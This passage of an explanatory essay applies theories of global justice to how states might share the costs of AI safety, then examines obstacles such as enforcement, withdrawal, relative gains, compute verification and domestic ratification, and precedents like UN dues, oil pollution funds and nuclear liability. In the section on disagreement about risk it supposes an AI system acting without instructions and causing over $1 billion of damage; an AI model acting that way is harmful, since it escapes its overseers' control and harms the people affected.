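The argument also has a logical gap, because even if coercion always creates a duty to care about inequality, other things might create that duty too. *A Brief for Pluralism* uses this point to argue that coercion can be one ground of global justice among several. Caney, in *Coercion, Justification and Inequality*, denies that the duty depends on a coercive state, and thinks it unjust that some people have vastly better opportunities than others, wherever they live.

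### What citizens provide for each other

Andrea Sangiovanni also limits duties of equality to members of the same state, but for a different reason. In *Global Justice, Reciprocity, and the State* (2007), he imagines that an attack disables a country's police and army, but its people keep paying taxes and obeying the law. He thinks they would still owe each other just as much, and concludes that coercion cannot be the source of the duty.

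He argues that citizens and residents together maintain a state that protects them from attack and upholds a stable system of property. Without these goods, nobody could form and carry out a plan of life. A successful shopkeeper therefore owes part of her success to the people who sustain the state, and a fair return means a more equal distribution among them. Foreigners contribute little to that state, so they have no claim to an equal share. If an international system produces collective goods, its members also owe each other a fair return, but only for those goods.

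Critics reply that a country's security and property already depend partly on other states. Abizadeh objects to the condition that duties of justice begin only once people jointly provide a public good, because it implies that those who refuse to provide one owe nothing. He imagines two societies that exchange no goods, money or people. One pollutes the air and poisons the other's lakes because it will not coordinate with anyone. The victims have no joint scheme on which to base a claim. Abizadeh does not claim to settle whether distributive justice applies to such a case, and Sangiovanni could reasonably call the poisoning a different kind of wrong, unrelated to equal shares.

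### Nations and their choices

Miller's case for borders includes the claim that people share more willingly with compatriots. He argues separately, in *National Responsibility and Global Justice* (2007), that members of a nation can share responsibility for what it does. He compares a nation to a firm that its workers own and run. If most of them vote for a process that pollutes a river, those who voted against it must still help pay for the cleanup, because they had a fair say and shared the profits. Likewise, a nation that saves and one that squanders are each responsible for the results, and constantly evening out those results would leave neither in control of its own future.

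Miller also doubts that anyone can measure equality between nations. If one village has a football pitch and another has a tennis court, nobody can say which is better off without knowing what the villagers value. He still accepts that everyone is entitled to a basic minimum, that nations must not exploit each other and that each should be able to govern itself. He is less willing to hold people responsible for what a dictator does.

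Thomas Pogge, a German philosopher who studied under Rawls, thinks international rules are partly responsible for dictators. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he points out that whoever seizes control of a country can sell its oil and borrow in its name, and buyers and lenders will treat the deals as valid. This rewards coups and helps corrupt governments survive. Rich states impose and uphold these rules, so Pogge accuses them of harming the poor, which is worse than failing to help. Miller cannot dismiss this as an appeal for global equality, because he accepts a duty not to harm foreigners.

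The claim that the rules harm the poor requires a point of comparison. Mathias Risse notes that most people in history were desperately poor, so compared with the past, contact with rich countries may have made poor ones better off. Alan Patten thinks Pogge implicitly compares the present with a perfectly just world. Cohen adds that geography and local politics also cause poverty. Pogge replies that he is comparing today's rules with feasible alternatives that would leave fewer people in severe poverty. This comparison is reasonable, but how much poverty other rules would prevent is an open empirical question.

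The comparison is easier for AI because it doesn't require first explaining the whole history of a country's economy. One can compare the country's exposure to a foreign company's model with what that exposure would be if the company had not built the model or had built it more carefully.

### Whether borders matter at all

All the statist arguments assume that one person owes another a more equal share only if a special relationship exists between them. In *Justice Beyond Borders* (2005), Simon Caney imagines a rich society and a very poor one that know of each other but have no contact. A person in the rich society gets far more than someone in the poor one who has the same abilities and needs and works just as hard. Caney sees nothing that entitles the luckier person to the difference.

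The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an opposing example. Suppose the world has become perfectly just, and then Atlantis rises from the sea. Each Atlantean owns a few diamonds and is much richer than the average person. If equality matters whatever the relationship between people, the Atlanteans must give diamonds to strangers who already have enough. Many people find that hard to believe. The two examples do not really conflict, though, because Caney's second society is desperately poor and the people who meet the Atlanteans are not. Caney's case may trouble us because of that poverty, which a minimum standard of living for everyone would remove.

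In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer argued that people who can prevent something very bad without giving up anything of comparable importance ought to do it. His argument doesn't depend on valuing equality for its own sake. He held that distance makes no moral difference, so a starving stranger abroad has the same claim to help as a neighbour's child. Statists can accept part of this as a humanitarian duty, but Singer's version could require a comfortable person to keep giving until a further gift would do about as much harm as good.

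### Three different demands

These arguments are mainly about wealth and poverty, and they often conflate three demands that differ in size and purpose. Suppose a country, D, has 20 million people and an average income of $2,000 a year. In the simplified world of the earlier examples, the average income is $12,500. Raising D to that average would take $210 billion a year. If 5 million of D's people each fall $300 short of a decent minimum, closing that gap would take $1.5 billion. If AI built elsewhere forces D to spend $400 million a year on safeguards, the third demand is to share that much smaller cost.

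These duties also end at different points. A duty to equalise wealth lasts as long as the gap does, while a duty to provide a minimum ends when everyone has reached it. A duty to share the cost of protection lasts as long as the danger and can benefit a country that is already rich. Norway, for example, has no claim to poverty relief but could still ask who will pay to protect it from AI developed by others.

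| | Equalise wealth across borders? | Bring people up to a minimum? | Share the cost of protection fairly? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rawls | No | Yes, by helping burdened societies until they govern themselves decently | Yes, on terms that equal peoples could accept |
| Nagel | No | Yes, as a humanitarian duty | Mostly a matter for agreement between states |
| Blake | No | Yes | Yes, where one state endangers or coerces another's people |
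| Sangiovanni | No | Yes | Yes, among those who provide the protection together |
| Miller | No | Yes | Yes, according to each nation's responsibility |
| Beitz | Only inequality that helps the world's worst-off may remain | Yes | Yes, on terms that favour the worst-off |
| Pogge | His argument about harm does not require it | Yes, mainly by reforming harmful rules | Yes, with those who impose the danger paying |
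| Caney | Yes, for opportunities | Yes | Yes |
| Singer | Only as a way to prevent suffering | Yes | Yes, in whatever way prevents most harm |

The last column is partly an inference, because the works behind the table contain little about sharing the cost of a common danger. The inference is fairly secure, though, because the five philosophers at the top of the table deny only that people owe foreigners an equal share of wealth. None of them thinks a government may freely endanger foreigners. If a factory poisons a river that flows into another country, its owners do wrong even though the people downstream have a different government. Paying for a filter would not make the two countries more equal than they were before the factory opened, so the owners can owe that payment without owing the people downstream an equal share of wealth.

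Some risk to foreigners is unavoidable. Airliners, for example, fly over other countries and occasionally crash. But if two countries both have airlines, each exposes the other to a similar small risk and both gain from air travel. D has no AI companies that put A's people in comparable danger, and D may get few of the profits from A's AI companies. A statist can object to such a one-sided arrangement without wanting to equalise incomes.

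Fair terms of cooperation do not require a shared state either. In Rawls's theory, peoples take part as equals in the agreements that bind them, and a representative who did not know whether her people would be A or D would be unlikely to let A keep the profits while D paid for the damage. Sangiovanni's account fits even better, because a joint safety programme would produce a collective good, protection from attack or disaster, and the states that sustained it would owe each other a fair return. It is harder to derive a duty to start the programme from his theory, since the duty of reciprocity arises only once there is something to reciprocate.

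Nagel's view is the hardest of the five to reconcile with a duty to share costs fairly. He treats agreements between states mostly as bargains that each state makes for its own people's benefit, within humanitarian limits. On his view, states may share costs and must keep the promises they make, but he has little basis for calling the shares unfair if D accepts a bad deal.

Cosmopolitans may object that the three demands cannot be separated. If D is poor because of past injustice, a split that looks fair today starts from an unfair position. This is a good reason to think cost-sharing falls short of full justice, but not to delay it, because D's people would be worse off with neither the wealth nor the protection. Most of the principles discussed earlier for setting shares also work without a global theory of equality. Ability to pay comes closest to needing one, but even a statist can let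 poor countries pay less to keep them above the minimum.

### A country with no AI industry

Suppose A and B, whose companies build nearly all frontier AI, ask D to adopt the $400 million of safeguards. D would spend $300 million protecting its own hospitals and power grid from criminals who use AI. The other $100 million would pay for guarding a data centre and checking orders at laboratories that make DNA, which would mainly protect other countries. The total is 1 per cent of D's national income.

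Rawls would first ask whether D can govern itself decently. If it cannot, richer peoples owe it help building the institutions it lacks, which might include sending engineers to train its inspectors. If it can, the duty of assistance entitles it to nothing, however poor it is, and D must rely on fair terms. D may decline to sign a treaty but must comply with any it signs. Nagel would make the humanitarian minimum the main test. A and B would have to help if the $400 million came out of D's spending on food or basic medicine. Otherwise D would get only what it could bargain for.

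For Blake, a request from A coerces nobody, but if A threatens to cut D off from chips and AI services, it has to justify the threat to D's people as autonomous individuals. A could probably justify using the threat to enforce a rule that protects them at A's expense, but less easily one that makes them pay for A's safety. Republican philosophers, who think freedom means not living at another's mercy, would object even without a threat, because A can decide alone how much danger D's people live with. These philosophers would want D to have some say in that decision.

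Sangiovanni's principle supports A and B paying the $100 million, because D's work would protect them. If A replied that D owes something back because it also benefits from the safety research A funds, the reply would be weak to the extent that the research only reduces a danger A's companies created, since A does D no favour by reducing that danger.

Miller would ask who made the decisions that led to each cost. D is responsible for hosting the data centre if it took fees for it, and for any ordinary computer security it had neglected before AI made attacks easier. Decisions made in A and B caused the rest of the costs. If half of the $300 million would have been good practice anyway, D owes $150 million and the AI-producing countries owe $250 million. Pogge would probably agree on who should pay for the added risk, and would insist that the payment is compensation, not aid. He would also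 have reason to worry if D's ruler had seized power by force, because the money could help keep him in office. A and B could avoid this by paying the hospitals' suppliers directly.

Under Beitz's global difference principle, richer people would pay the whole $400 million and owe a great deal more. Caney's view also supports a large transfer, but because he cares about individuals, he would consider differences between people within each country. A wealthy landowner in D may owe more than a nurse in A. Under either view, D's poorest people should not have to give up anything for the safeguards.

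Singer's reasoning is the least favourable to D. If A refuses to pay and the safeguards would prevent many deaths at a modest cost, D's government ought to adopt them anyway, even though the arrangement is unfair, just as his rescuer had to go back for a second drowning child. A statist could more easily defend D's refusal, at least for the $100 million that protects others. That defence is weaker if thieves could use a model stolen from D's data centre to attack a third country. D did not create the model, but once it agrees to host the model, guarding it carelessly would put other people at risk, and D owes foreigners the same duty of care that it claims from A.

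## Obstacles between states that a single country does not face

D's government can raise a tax to pay for better protection of its hospitals and send inspectors to check the work. But it cannot tax A and B or inspect what they do within their borders, even if they accept that they owe D $250 million towards the cost. Knowing who ought to pay is therefore not enough, although governments have found partial substitutes for most of the powers they lack over each other.

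### No one can tax a state

If a British company refuses to pay its taxes, officials can usually take the money from its bank account. No international body has that power over a government. Chatham House notes that even the United Nations generally cannot overrule its members on technology.

The best substitute is to withhold something the debtor wants. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes an international agency that would check how each country regulates its frontier developers, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency inspects civilian nuclear sites. Countries that failed the check could not import the most advanced AI chips. Members of a cost-sharing agreement could also make these imports conditional on each country paying its share.

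The threat of losing chip imports weakens as B learns to make its own chips. It is also useless against A, which controls the supply and could stop paying and still keep its chips.

### Members can leave

A state can usually leave a treaty just by giving notice. The United States has withdrawn from climate accords and the World Health Organization, and in Chatham House's view these withdrawals have undermined the institutions that remain. By contrast, Canada's Supreme Court held in 1998 that Quebec could not secede on its own authority and that, even after a clear vote for independence, it would have to negotiate terms with the rest of the country.

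Members can make leaving more expensive by paying a deposit when they join. Suppose B owes $2 billion a year and has paid a $4 billion deposit that it loses if it leaves early. If B's government faces an election in 18 months, leaving now would save it $3 billion by then but lose it the $4 billion. Over five years, though, leaving would save $10 billion, so the deposit delays departures more than it prevents them.

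Countries that leave an international organization sometimes keep paying for commitments they made as members. When Britain left the European Union (EU), it accepted a bill for spending and pensions it had already agreed to, partly because it wanted a trade agreement afterwards. A promise to slow down AI development is harder to protect this way, because a country that has paused can resume as soon as it leaves.

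### Rivals care who gains more

A state may turn down an agreement that would leave it better off because its partner would gain more. Joseph Grieco argued in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation* (1988) that states have no authority above them to keep the peace, so they worry that a partner who gains more now will be a stronger enemy later. By contrast, Ontario has little reason to refuse a federal research programme just because Quebec will gain more from it, since it does not expect Quebec to use the advantage against it by force.

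Grieco suggested a formula for how such a state judges an agreement:

U = V − k(W − V).

Here V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain, and k is the weight the state puts on the gap between them. Suppose that, after each state pays its share of the cost, a safety pact would leave A better off by 3 and B by 1, and that neither gains anything without a pact. B's score for the pact is 1 − 2k, so B refuses if k is greater than 0.5.

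A could repair the pact by paying B. Each unit A pays raises B's gain by one and narrows the gap by two. B's score reaches zero when A pays (2k − 1)/(2k + 1).

| B's weight on the gap (k) | B's score without a payment | Payment needed from A | Gains after the payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | None | A 3, B 1 |
| 0.5 | 0 | None | A 3, B 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0.33 | A 2.67, B 1.33 |
| 2 | −3 | 0.60 | A 2.40, B 1.60 |

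A score of zero leaves B indifferent, so A should offer slightly more, which still leaves A much better off than without a pact. If A pays 1, both countries gain 2, and B accepts however much it dislikes unequal gains. Instead of sending cash, A can cover part of B's share of the safety costs. A rule that charges the stronger country more may therefore be necessary to get the weaker country to sign, as well as a matter of fairness.

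Compensation works only if both states measure the gains in the same way, but each has a reason to understate its own gain. Money may also be a poor substitute for what B fears losing. If A's gain of 3 consists mostly of a lasting military lead, B may not think that any payment A could afford would make up for it.

Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, argues that Grieco was too pessimistic, even if states distrust each other as much as he thought. A state compares an agreement with what will happen otherwise, which may be worse than zero. It may hate to see an ally gain more than it does, but it will still join the alliance if the alternative is destruction. If B thinks an unrestrained AI race would leave A and B each 5 worse off, then at a k of 1 it scores the race at −5 and the unrepaired pact at −1, so it signs without a payment. This is a strong reply for AI, provided B believes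 in the danger.

The number of states matters too. Suppose an agreement gives A a gain of 3 and B a gain of 1, while C stays out and gains nothing. By joining, B falls 2 behind A but moves 1 ahead of C. In *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation* (Grieco, Powell and Snidal 1993), Snidal defends his result that relative gains matter less as the number of states rises, while Grieco objects that Snidal's assumptions avoid the problem. Even if Snidal is right, his result offers limited reassurance about AI, because two countries are far ahead of the rest.

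*'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), a post on a political scientist's blog, draws on Robert Powell's work to argue that k should be explained rather than assumed. States care more about gaps when they have reason to fear an attack. The post also argues that when two states divide anything worth fighting over, one can get more only if the other gets less. That is true of chips, markets and a head start in AI, but not of a lower chance of catastrophe, which is a public good. An AI agreement usually involves both kinds of good, so negotiators would do well to separate safety measures from the sharing of commercial gains where they can.

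### Inspectors may also be spies

A national regulator can demand a company's confidential records and punish an official who leaks them. When rival states inspect each other, an inspector may work for a foreign intelligence service, and the country under inspection cannot punish him once he has returned home.

This difficulty limits which safety costs states can share. A bank statement can prove that B paid $2 billion into a fund, but it is much harder to prove that B used a quarter of its data centres' computing power for safety or refrained from training a forbidden model. If states cannot verify such claims, they can share the cost of research but have little basis for sharing the costs of restraint, which may be larger.

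Researchers have therefore looked for checks that confirm one narrow fact and reveal little else. Proposals from 2025 and 2026 tend to combine methods such as tracking chips from the factory, putting sealed monitoring devices in data centres, rerunning samples of a computation in a secure facility, and protecting employees who report violations. Researchers generally think that no single method is enough and that much of the equipment still has to be built and tested against a state that is determined to cheat.

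Belfield describes a simple check on whether chips are in use. An auditor sends mathematical puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A chip that does not answer in time may be busy with an unreported training run, but the auditor cannot tell what it is computing. If 2 per cent of the chips are secretly busy and the auditor tests 100 at random, the chance of finding at least one is about 87 per cent. The chance is zero if the secret run uses chips missing from the auditor's list, so such schemes also need a reliable register of chips.

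Letting the host examine the inspectors' equipment also helps. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) cites the Open Skies Treaty, which allows members to fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over each other's territory. The country being observed may first inspect the aircraft to check that it carries only the agreed sensors, or supply its own aircraft instead. A country could also take apart a monitoring device before allowing one into a data centre. But the inspection procedure did not keep the two main rivals in the treaty. The United States left in 2020 and Russia in 2021.

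Rivals can share some kinds of safety research more easily than others. Bucknall and colleagues identify four dangers: joint work could make AI more capable everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose secrets, or give the rival an opening to do harm, for example by hiding a back door in shared software. Training a model on people's ratings of its answers illustrates the first danger, because it was a safety technique that also made models perform better. Joint work on tests of whether a model can help to build biological or nuclear weapons could expose secrets, because designing the tests may require classified knowledge.

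Verification methods and shared protocols look more suitable for cooperation between states. This is encouraging, because a common fund could begin by paying for tools that a wider agreement would need. During the Cold War, American and Soviet scientists worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear weapons. The United States also gave the Soviet Union the basic design of a lock that prevents unauthorised use of a nuclear weapon. Both countries were safer if neither had an accident, and the early locks were simple enough to explain without revealing how the weapons worked. Much of AI safety may be harder to separate from the rest of the technology.

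### Nobody has the last word on the risk

Citizens of one country disagree about risk as much as governments do, but a parliament or regulator can settle on an official estimate, and even people who think it absurd have to obey the resulting law. No institution can do this for all the world's governments. Chatham House argues that agreements cannot proceed without a shared basic assessment of the risk, and that governments are poorly placed to reach one because companies control most of the testing of their own models.

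The United Nations has set up a scientific panel on AI that can give governments the same evidence, but they may still draw different conclusions from it. According to Chatham House, the UN's practice of deciding by consensus tends to reduce agreements to what the least willing member will accept.

Governments could avoid part of the dispute by agreeing now on what they will do if a particular event occurs. Suppose government A thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that, within three years, an AI system acting without instructions will cause more than $1 billion of damage. Government B puts the chance at 2 per cent and promises to pay $2 billion into a safety fund if it happens. B expects to pay $40 million on average, while A expects the fund to receive $1 billion on average.

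The promise also helps separate sincere doubters from free riders. A government that really thinks the event is very unlikely should expect the promise to cost it little, so if B refuses, A has some reason to suspect that B is more worried than it admits. But the parties would still need someone they both trust to decide whether the event had happened, and the first serious accident might be too large for money raised afterwards to help much.

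### Each government has to carry the deal at home

When a national parliament passes a safety tax, the members who voted against it have to pay too, but an international agreement needs separate approval in every country that joins. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) compares negotiating such an agreement to playing at two tables at once. A leader deals with foreign governments at one table and with domestic legislators, ministries and interest groups at the other, and a move that makes sense at one can be ruinous at the other. Dictators face this problem too, because generals or party officials can block a deal as effectively as voters can.

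Putnam calls the set of agreements that a country would approve its win-set. Negotiators can succeed only if all the win-sets overlap. Suppose that A, B and the rest of the world want to raise $10 billion, and that their legislatures would approve paying at most $6 billion, $2.5 billion and $2 billion respectively. Those limits add up to $10.5 billion, so a deal is possible. If B's legislature lowers its limit to $1.5 billion, the limits add up to only $9.5 billion and no deal is possible.

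A limit of $2 billion, however, would still allow a deal if the others paid the most they could, and would save B up to $500 million. B's negotiator therefore has a reason to exaggerate the opposition at home. American diplomats cited a real domestic constraint in the 1970s, when they reminded Panama that any canal treaty would need the votes of 67 senators.

A government may break a promise because it does not want to keep it or because it cannot get domestic approval, which Putnam calls involuntary defection. Penalties are less effective at deterring involuntary defection because the leader who made the promise may already be doing everything possible to keep it. Outsiders can struggle to tell which reason applies, and a leader who has changed his mind can blame the legislature.

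The most promising approach is to find people in each government who already want what other countries are asking for. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany agreed to stimulate its economy by 1 per cent of national product, Japan promised to aim for faster growth, and the United States promised to end its controls on oil prices. Putnam found that a powerful minority in each government had favoured its country's part of the deal but could not get it through without foreign pressure. President Carter kept the American promise, although West Germany and Japan had acted more than six months before he decided to lift the controls. An AI agreement could similarly help officials who want to regulate their own developers but keep losing the argument to colleagues who fear falling behind.

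### A difference of kind or of degree

The EU's recovery fund is a good test of how far states can overcome these obstacles without becoming one country. In July 2020, during the Covid-19 pandemic, the leaders of its 27 members agreed to borrow up to €750 billion together (in 2018 prices), with €390 billion for grants and €360 billion for loans. The EU has no general power to tax, so members backed the borrowing by promising larger contributions to its budget if necessary, until it finishes repaying the debt in 2058. If a member fails to pay when asked, the EU can make the others cover the gap temporarily, but the defaulter still owes the money.

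As is common, the fund had trouble winning approval at home. The Netherlands, Austria, Denmark and Sweden resisted, and got the grants cut from the €500 billion that France and Germany had first suggested. They also won larger discounts on their own contributions to the budget. Every member then had to approve the borrowing, which took until the end of May 2021. Germany's constitutional court delayed the country's approval for several weeks, and Finland's parliament needed a two-thirds majority.

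The EU paid out the money in stages as countries met agreed targets, and withheld payments from Hungary and Poland because of concerns about their courts. So a group of states can borrow together, collect from each other and attach conditions to payments. In these respects, a group of countries seems to differ from a single country only in degree.

But the EU already had a common court, a budget and decades of shared law, and its members could all see the pandemic. They also had little to fear from one another. The Dutch government complained about the cost of grants to Italy, but it did not expect Italy to use the money to arm itself against the Netherlands, and the EU could check Italian reforms without looking at military secrets. Relative gains and inspections are much harder problems between the United States and China because each has to plan for possible war, and this comes closer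 to a difference in kind from the problems within a single country.

A transfer is much easier to keep going once a central government exists, as in Canada. Its equalisation programme gives federal money to provinces that can raise less revenue of their own. In October 2021, Alberta, one of the richest provinces, held a referendum on removing the commitment to these payments from the constitution, and about 62 per cent of voters supported removal. The payments continued because Albertans pay federal taxes directly to the federal government and no province can change the constitution alone. By contrast, if a majority in the Dutch parliament had rejected the recovery fund in 2021, the whole plan would have stopped.

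People within one country may resent sharing costs as much as foreigners do, and a common nationality did not persuade most of Alberta's voters to accept it. But Canada can continue sharing without their consent. States that want to share the cost of AI safety can make promises that are hard to escape later, as the EU's members did, but each state has to agree first.

### The advantage of having few developers

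In one respect, states face an easier task with AI than with many other shared problems, because they have fewer actors to regulate. Almost everybody burns fuel, so a climate agreement has to change what billions of people do. Belfield estimates that rules for frontier AI could focus on five to ten very large companies. Many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three firms, while each type of sensitive nuclear equipment that governments control has six to 59 manufacturers.

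Most frontier AI developers are based in the United States and China, so those countries' laws could cover most frontier development. An agreement between the two would not need an international tax authority, because each government could charge its own developers and punish violators. Other countries could join later, and a delay in one small country's parliament would do little harm.

However, either of the two can block almost everything. Chatham House sees no incentive for the United States to bind its companies through an international agreement when it can regulate them at home. The advantage may also be temporary. Belfield assumes that the most capable models will continue to need enormous and expensive data centres. If better methods let smaller companies train such models, or let developers spread training across many ordinary sites, governments would have many more companies to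 find and more countries to persuade.

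## How existing international funds and insurance pools divide costs

Governments already divide the costs of many international bodies by formula. A country that joins one of the United Nations' 15 specialised agencies, for example, accepts a legal duty to pay an amount set by formula, called its assessed contribution. Other treaties charge companies directly or require them to buy insurance. An AI safety fund could copy any of these methods, but each has weaknesses that AI would make worse.

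### Shares by income, ships and trade

The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) sets member states' shares of the UN's regular budget for 2025 to 2027, based mainly on their capacity to pay. The calculation starts with each country's national income, averaged over three and six years so that one bad year does not distort it, and makes an allowance for debt. Countries with below-average income per head then get a discount, and upper and lower limits apply at the end.

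Country D from the earlier example has an average income of $2,000, which is 84 per cent below the world average of $12,500. The UN discount is 80 per cent of that gap, or about 67 per cent, so only about $13 billion of D's $40 billion national income counts. If the world were raising $10 billion, D's share would fall from $4 million to about $1.3 million. If D were among the least developed countries, whose shares are capped at 0.01 per cent, it would owe $1 million.

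No country pays more than 22 per cent. The United States pays that maximum, China pays just over 20 per cent, and Japan is third at about 7 per cent. If A and B paid the American and Chinese percentages of the $10 billion, A would owe $2.2 billion, B $2 billion and everyone else $5.8 billion. A has 26 per cent of world income, so the 22 per cent cap would save it $400 million, which the other members would have to pay.

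Some bodies charge members according to their activity in the relevant field instead of their income. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), which makes safety rules for shipping, charges members according to the tonnage of their merchant fleets. The World Trade Organization (WTO) charges them according to their share of international trade. Curl (2024), in *A Financial Primer on a New International AI Organization*, approves of both formulas because members who benefit more from the organisation also pay more.

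The choice of measure can greatly change what a country pays. Liberia pays the UN's minimum share of 0.001 per cent, or about $35,000 of the $3.45 billion regular budget for 2026. But its open registry, which lets foreign owners sail their ships under its flag, was the largest in the world by 2023. According to Maritimafrica's *Liberia Settles Fully it 2025 IMO Dues*, the country paid £5.5 million ($7.1 million), nearly 15 per cent of the IMO's £37.5 million budget for 2025.

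Self-interest helps explain why Liberia, one of the world's poorer countries, pays so much. It can recover the money from shipowners' fees, and its foreign ministry boasts of being the IMO's second-largest contributor, as allAfrica reported. Members who fall behind on their payments can also lose their voting rights, which matter to a country that relies on shipping for income.

A charge on frontier compute would have the same loophole as the charge on tonnage. A shipowner can avoid the tonnage charge by registering a ship elsewhere, and a developer could avoid the compute charge by renting chips in a country that has not joined the fund. A treaty could close the loophole by charging the state where the developer has its headquarters, although a developer can move its headquarters too.

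For a joint research programme, Curl suggests charging countries by how many researchers they have in it or how many papers those researchers publish. He uses the example of CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, where Italians make up 16.1 per cent of personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent. Under his rule, Italy would pay more than Germany despite having a smaller economy. Curl would cap payments and require hiring on merit to stop governments from gaming the formula. The rule seems a poor fit for AI safety because skilled researchers are scarce, and a country that lent the programme its best ones would be charged more.

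### When members do not pay

Most governments pay their UN dues without much pressure. By 30 September 2026, 141 of the 193 members had paid their share of the regular budget in full, according to Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026). The sums are small for most of them; India, the world's most populous country, paid $35 million.

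A few large payers account for most of the unpaid dues. Members still owed $1.46 billion to the UN regular budget, and India's delegate complained that a single state owed more than 90 per cent of it. He did not name the state, but the Congressional Research Service's *United Nations Issues* (2026) puts American arrears at $1.31 billion on the same date. The United States had paid $725 million in September, almost a full year's dues, but was still well over a year behind.

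The United States owed a further $2.95 billion for peacekeeping, which has its own scale of assessments. The UN charges it 26.15 per cent of that budget, but in 1994 Congress capped American payments at 25 per cent. On a budget of $5.4 billion, the difference adds about $62 million of debt a year. This is an example of the involuntary defection Putnam described, because the cap applies even when the president wants to pay in full.

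The UN's main penalty for unpaid dues is the loss of a member's vote in the General Assembly under Article 19 of its charter. casquebleu, in *Is the U.S. at risk of losing its vote at the UN?*, explains that this happens when a member's arrears exceed its dues for the previous two years, unless the Assembly decides that the member could not help falling behind. Lebanon lost its vote this way in 2023. The United States came close in 2025 but stayed under the limit. At current rates, two years of American dues for the regular budget and peacekeeping come to about $4.3 billion, and in September 2026 it owed almost exactly that. The penalty would have limited force against the United States, though, because it would keep its veto in the Security Council.

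When members of an international organisation pay late, the others do not automatically cover the shortfall, so the organisation spends less. The UN began 2026 with no cash reserves, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026), and the shortage has forced cuts to peacekeeping. In June the General Assembly amended a longstanding rule to ease the shortage, but Human Rights Watch (2026) reports that severe problems remain and blames late payment by the United States, China and other governments. The Express Tribune's *WTO plans 10% budget cut* (2026) reported in May that the WTO planned to cut its spending by about a tenth. The United States was one of ten members between one and two years behind on their payments, according to internal documents described by GDN Online.

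Some defaulters want to pay. Before an election to the IMO's governing council, Russia owed £370,000. Its transport ministry said it had tried to send the money but that sanctions had blocked transfers to the organisation's British bank, Lloyd's List reported. The IMO bars members more than a year behind on their dues from voting or standing in that election. It decided that the rule did not apply to Russia, which had paid everything due before 2024 and part of its bill for 2025. An AI fund that included both the United States and China would need a bank where neither could block the other's payments.

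An international body can keep a member that cannot afford its dues. During its debt crisis in 2011, Greece had to choose between paying CERN and keeping its own research institutes open. CERN temporarily suspended the country's fees instead of expelling it. The farmers who paid extra after the eight barns burned down gave similar help, though CERN also had a selfish reason to keep Greek physicists in its experiments.

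A member may also stop paying by leaving. On 7 January 2026, President Trump told American agencies to stop taking part in or funding 66 international organisations. The 66 included the UN climate convention, the source of the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities.

These defaults suggest a drawback to charging for AI safety by compute, even though that rule may be fair. If A stopped paying, an AI fund of $10 billion would lose $2.2 billion under the UN's percentages, but $7 billion, most of its income, under the compute rule. A ceiling on each member's share therefore protects the fund as well as the richest member. The members could keep the compute rule and still limit this danger by having A pay several years' dues in advance.

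### Charging the companies that receive oil

A levy on companies avoids the need to secure money from a national budget each year. The international oil pollution compensation funds pay for damage from tanker spills and raise their money from the companies that receive the oil. Any company or other body that receives more than 150,000 tonnes of crude and heavy fuel oil in a member state in a calendar year must contribute to the 1992 Fund (IOPC Funds, 2025). The law requires this even of companies that had nothing to do with a spill.

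A second pool, the Supplementary Fund, uses the same threshold but treats every member state as receiving at least a million tonnes of oil a year. The state itself pays any contributions needed to reach that minimum, so a country with a long coastline and little oil trade still has to contribute.

An AI version might charge developers by how much frontier compute they use. Suppose three large developers use 400, 300 and 200 units a year, and a start-up uses 5. The fund exempts anyone who uses fewer than 10 units, so the start-up pays nothing. If the fund needs $900 million, it charges the others $1 million per unit, which comes to $400 million, $300 million and $200 million. States without developers pay a small minimum.

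If the third developer's carelessness caused the accident that emptied the fund, that developer would still pay only $200 million, while its careful rivals would pay $700 million between them. Like any charge based on compute, this one does not reward care unless the fund can recover its losses from whoever was at fault.

Oil is also much easier to tax than AI. Officials can measure oil by the tonne when it arrives at a port, but a developer can spread a training run over several countries. A ship can spill no more oil than it carries, whereas a developer may not know how many people a model could harm. The levy also depends on governments making companies pay. If A's government turned against an AI fund, it could release its developers from the duty, and most of the money would disappear, as it does when a state defaults.

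### Insuring nuclear power

Nuclear power is a closer parallel to AI because an accident could cost more than any company can pay. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) examines how governments dealt with this problem and whether the same methods could compensate people whom AI harms in other countries.

In the 1950s, American companies were reluctant to build nuclear reactors. Insurers could not predict the possible losses, and the federal government did not want to promise unlimited public money to private businesses. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. Reactor operators had to buy private insurance, which was capped at $50 million to $65 million, and the government guaranteed further coverage above that. Insurers pooled the private coverage so that no single insurer would face the whole loss.

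European countries later adopted a similar structure in the Paris Convention of 1960. It now has three layers, which provide at least €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the country where the accident happens and €300 million from the member states together. At these minimums, if an accident did €1 billion of damage, the insurers would pay €700 million, the national government would pay €300 million and the other states would pay nothing. If it did €2 billion of damage, the three layers would cover only €1.5 billion.

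Under the nuclear liability conventions, the operator alone is liable for an accident, even if it did nothing wrong. Lawyers call this channelling. Victims do not have to work out whether the operator, the builder or a supplier made the mistake, and they can all claim in the country where the accident happened. The operator also has a strong reason to prevent accidents and terrorist attacks, since the conventions hold it liable for both. Germany and Austria objected during the drafting of the Paris Convention that a negligent supplier escapes liability and the operator may owe more than it can pay.

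Operators pay premiums because the law does not let them run a reactor otherwise, and the industry accepted this duty in exchange for protection from ruin. States found it harder to cooperate. The UN's Vienna Convention of 1963 lets each country choose its own liability limits, and until the late 1980s it had no link with the Paris Convention, so victims in a country that had joined one could not count on compensation for an accident in a country that had joined the other. Countries with little or no nuclear power asked why they should help pay for larger and riskier industries elsewhere, and D could ask A the same about AI.

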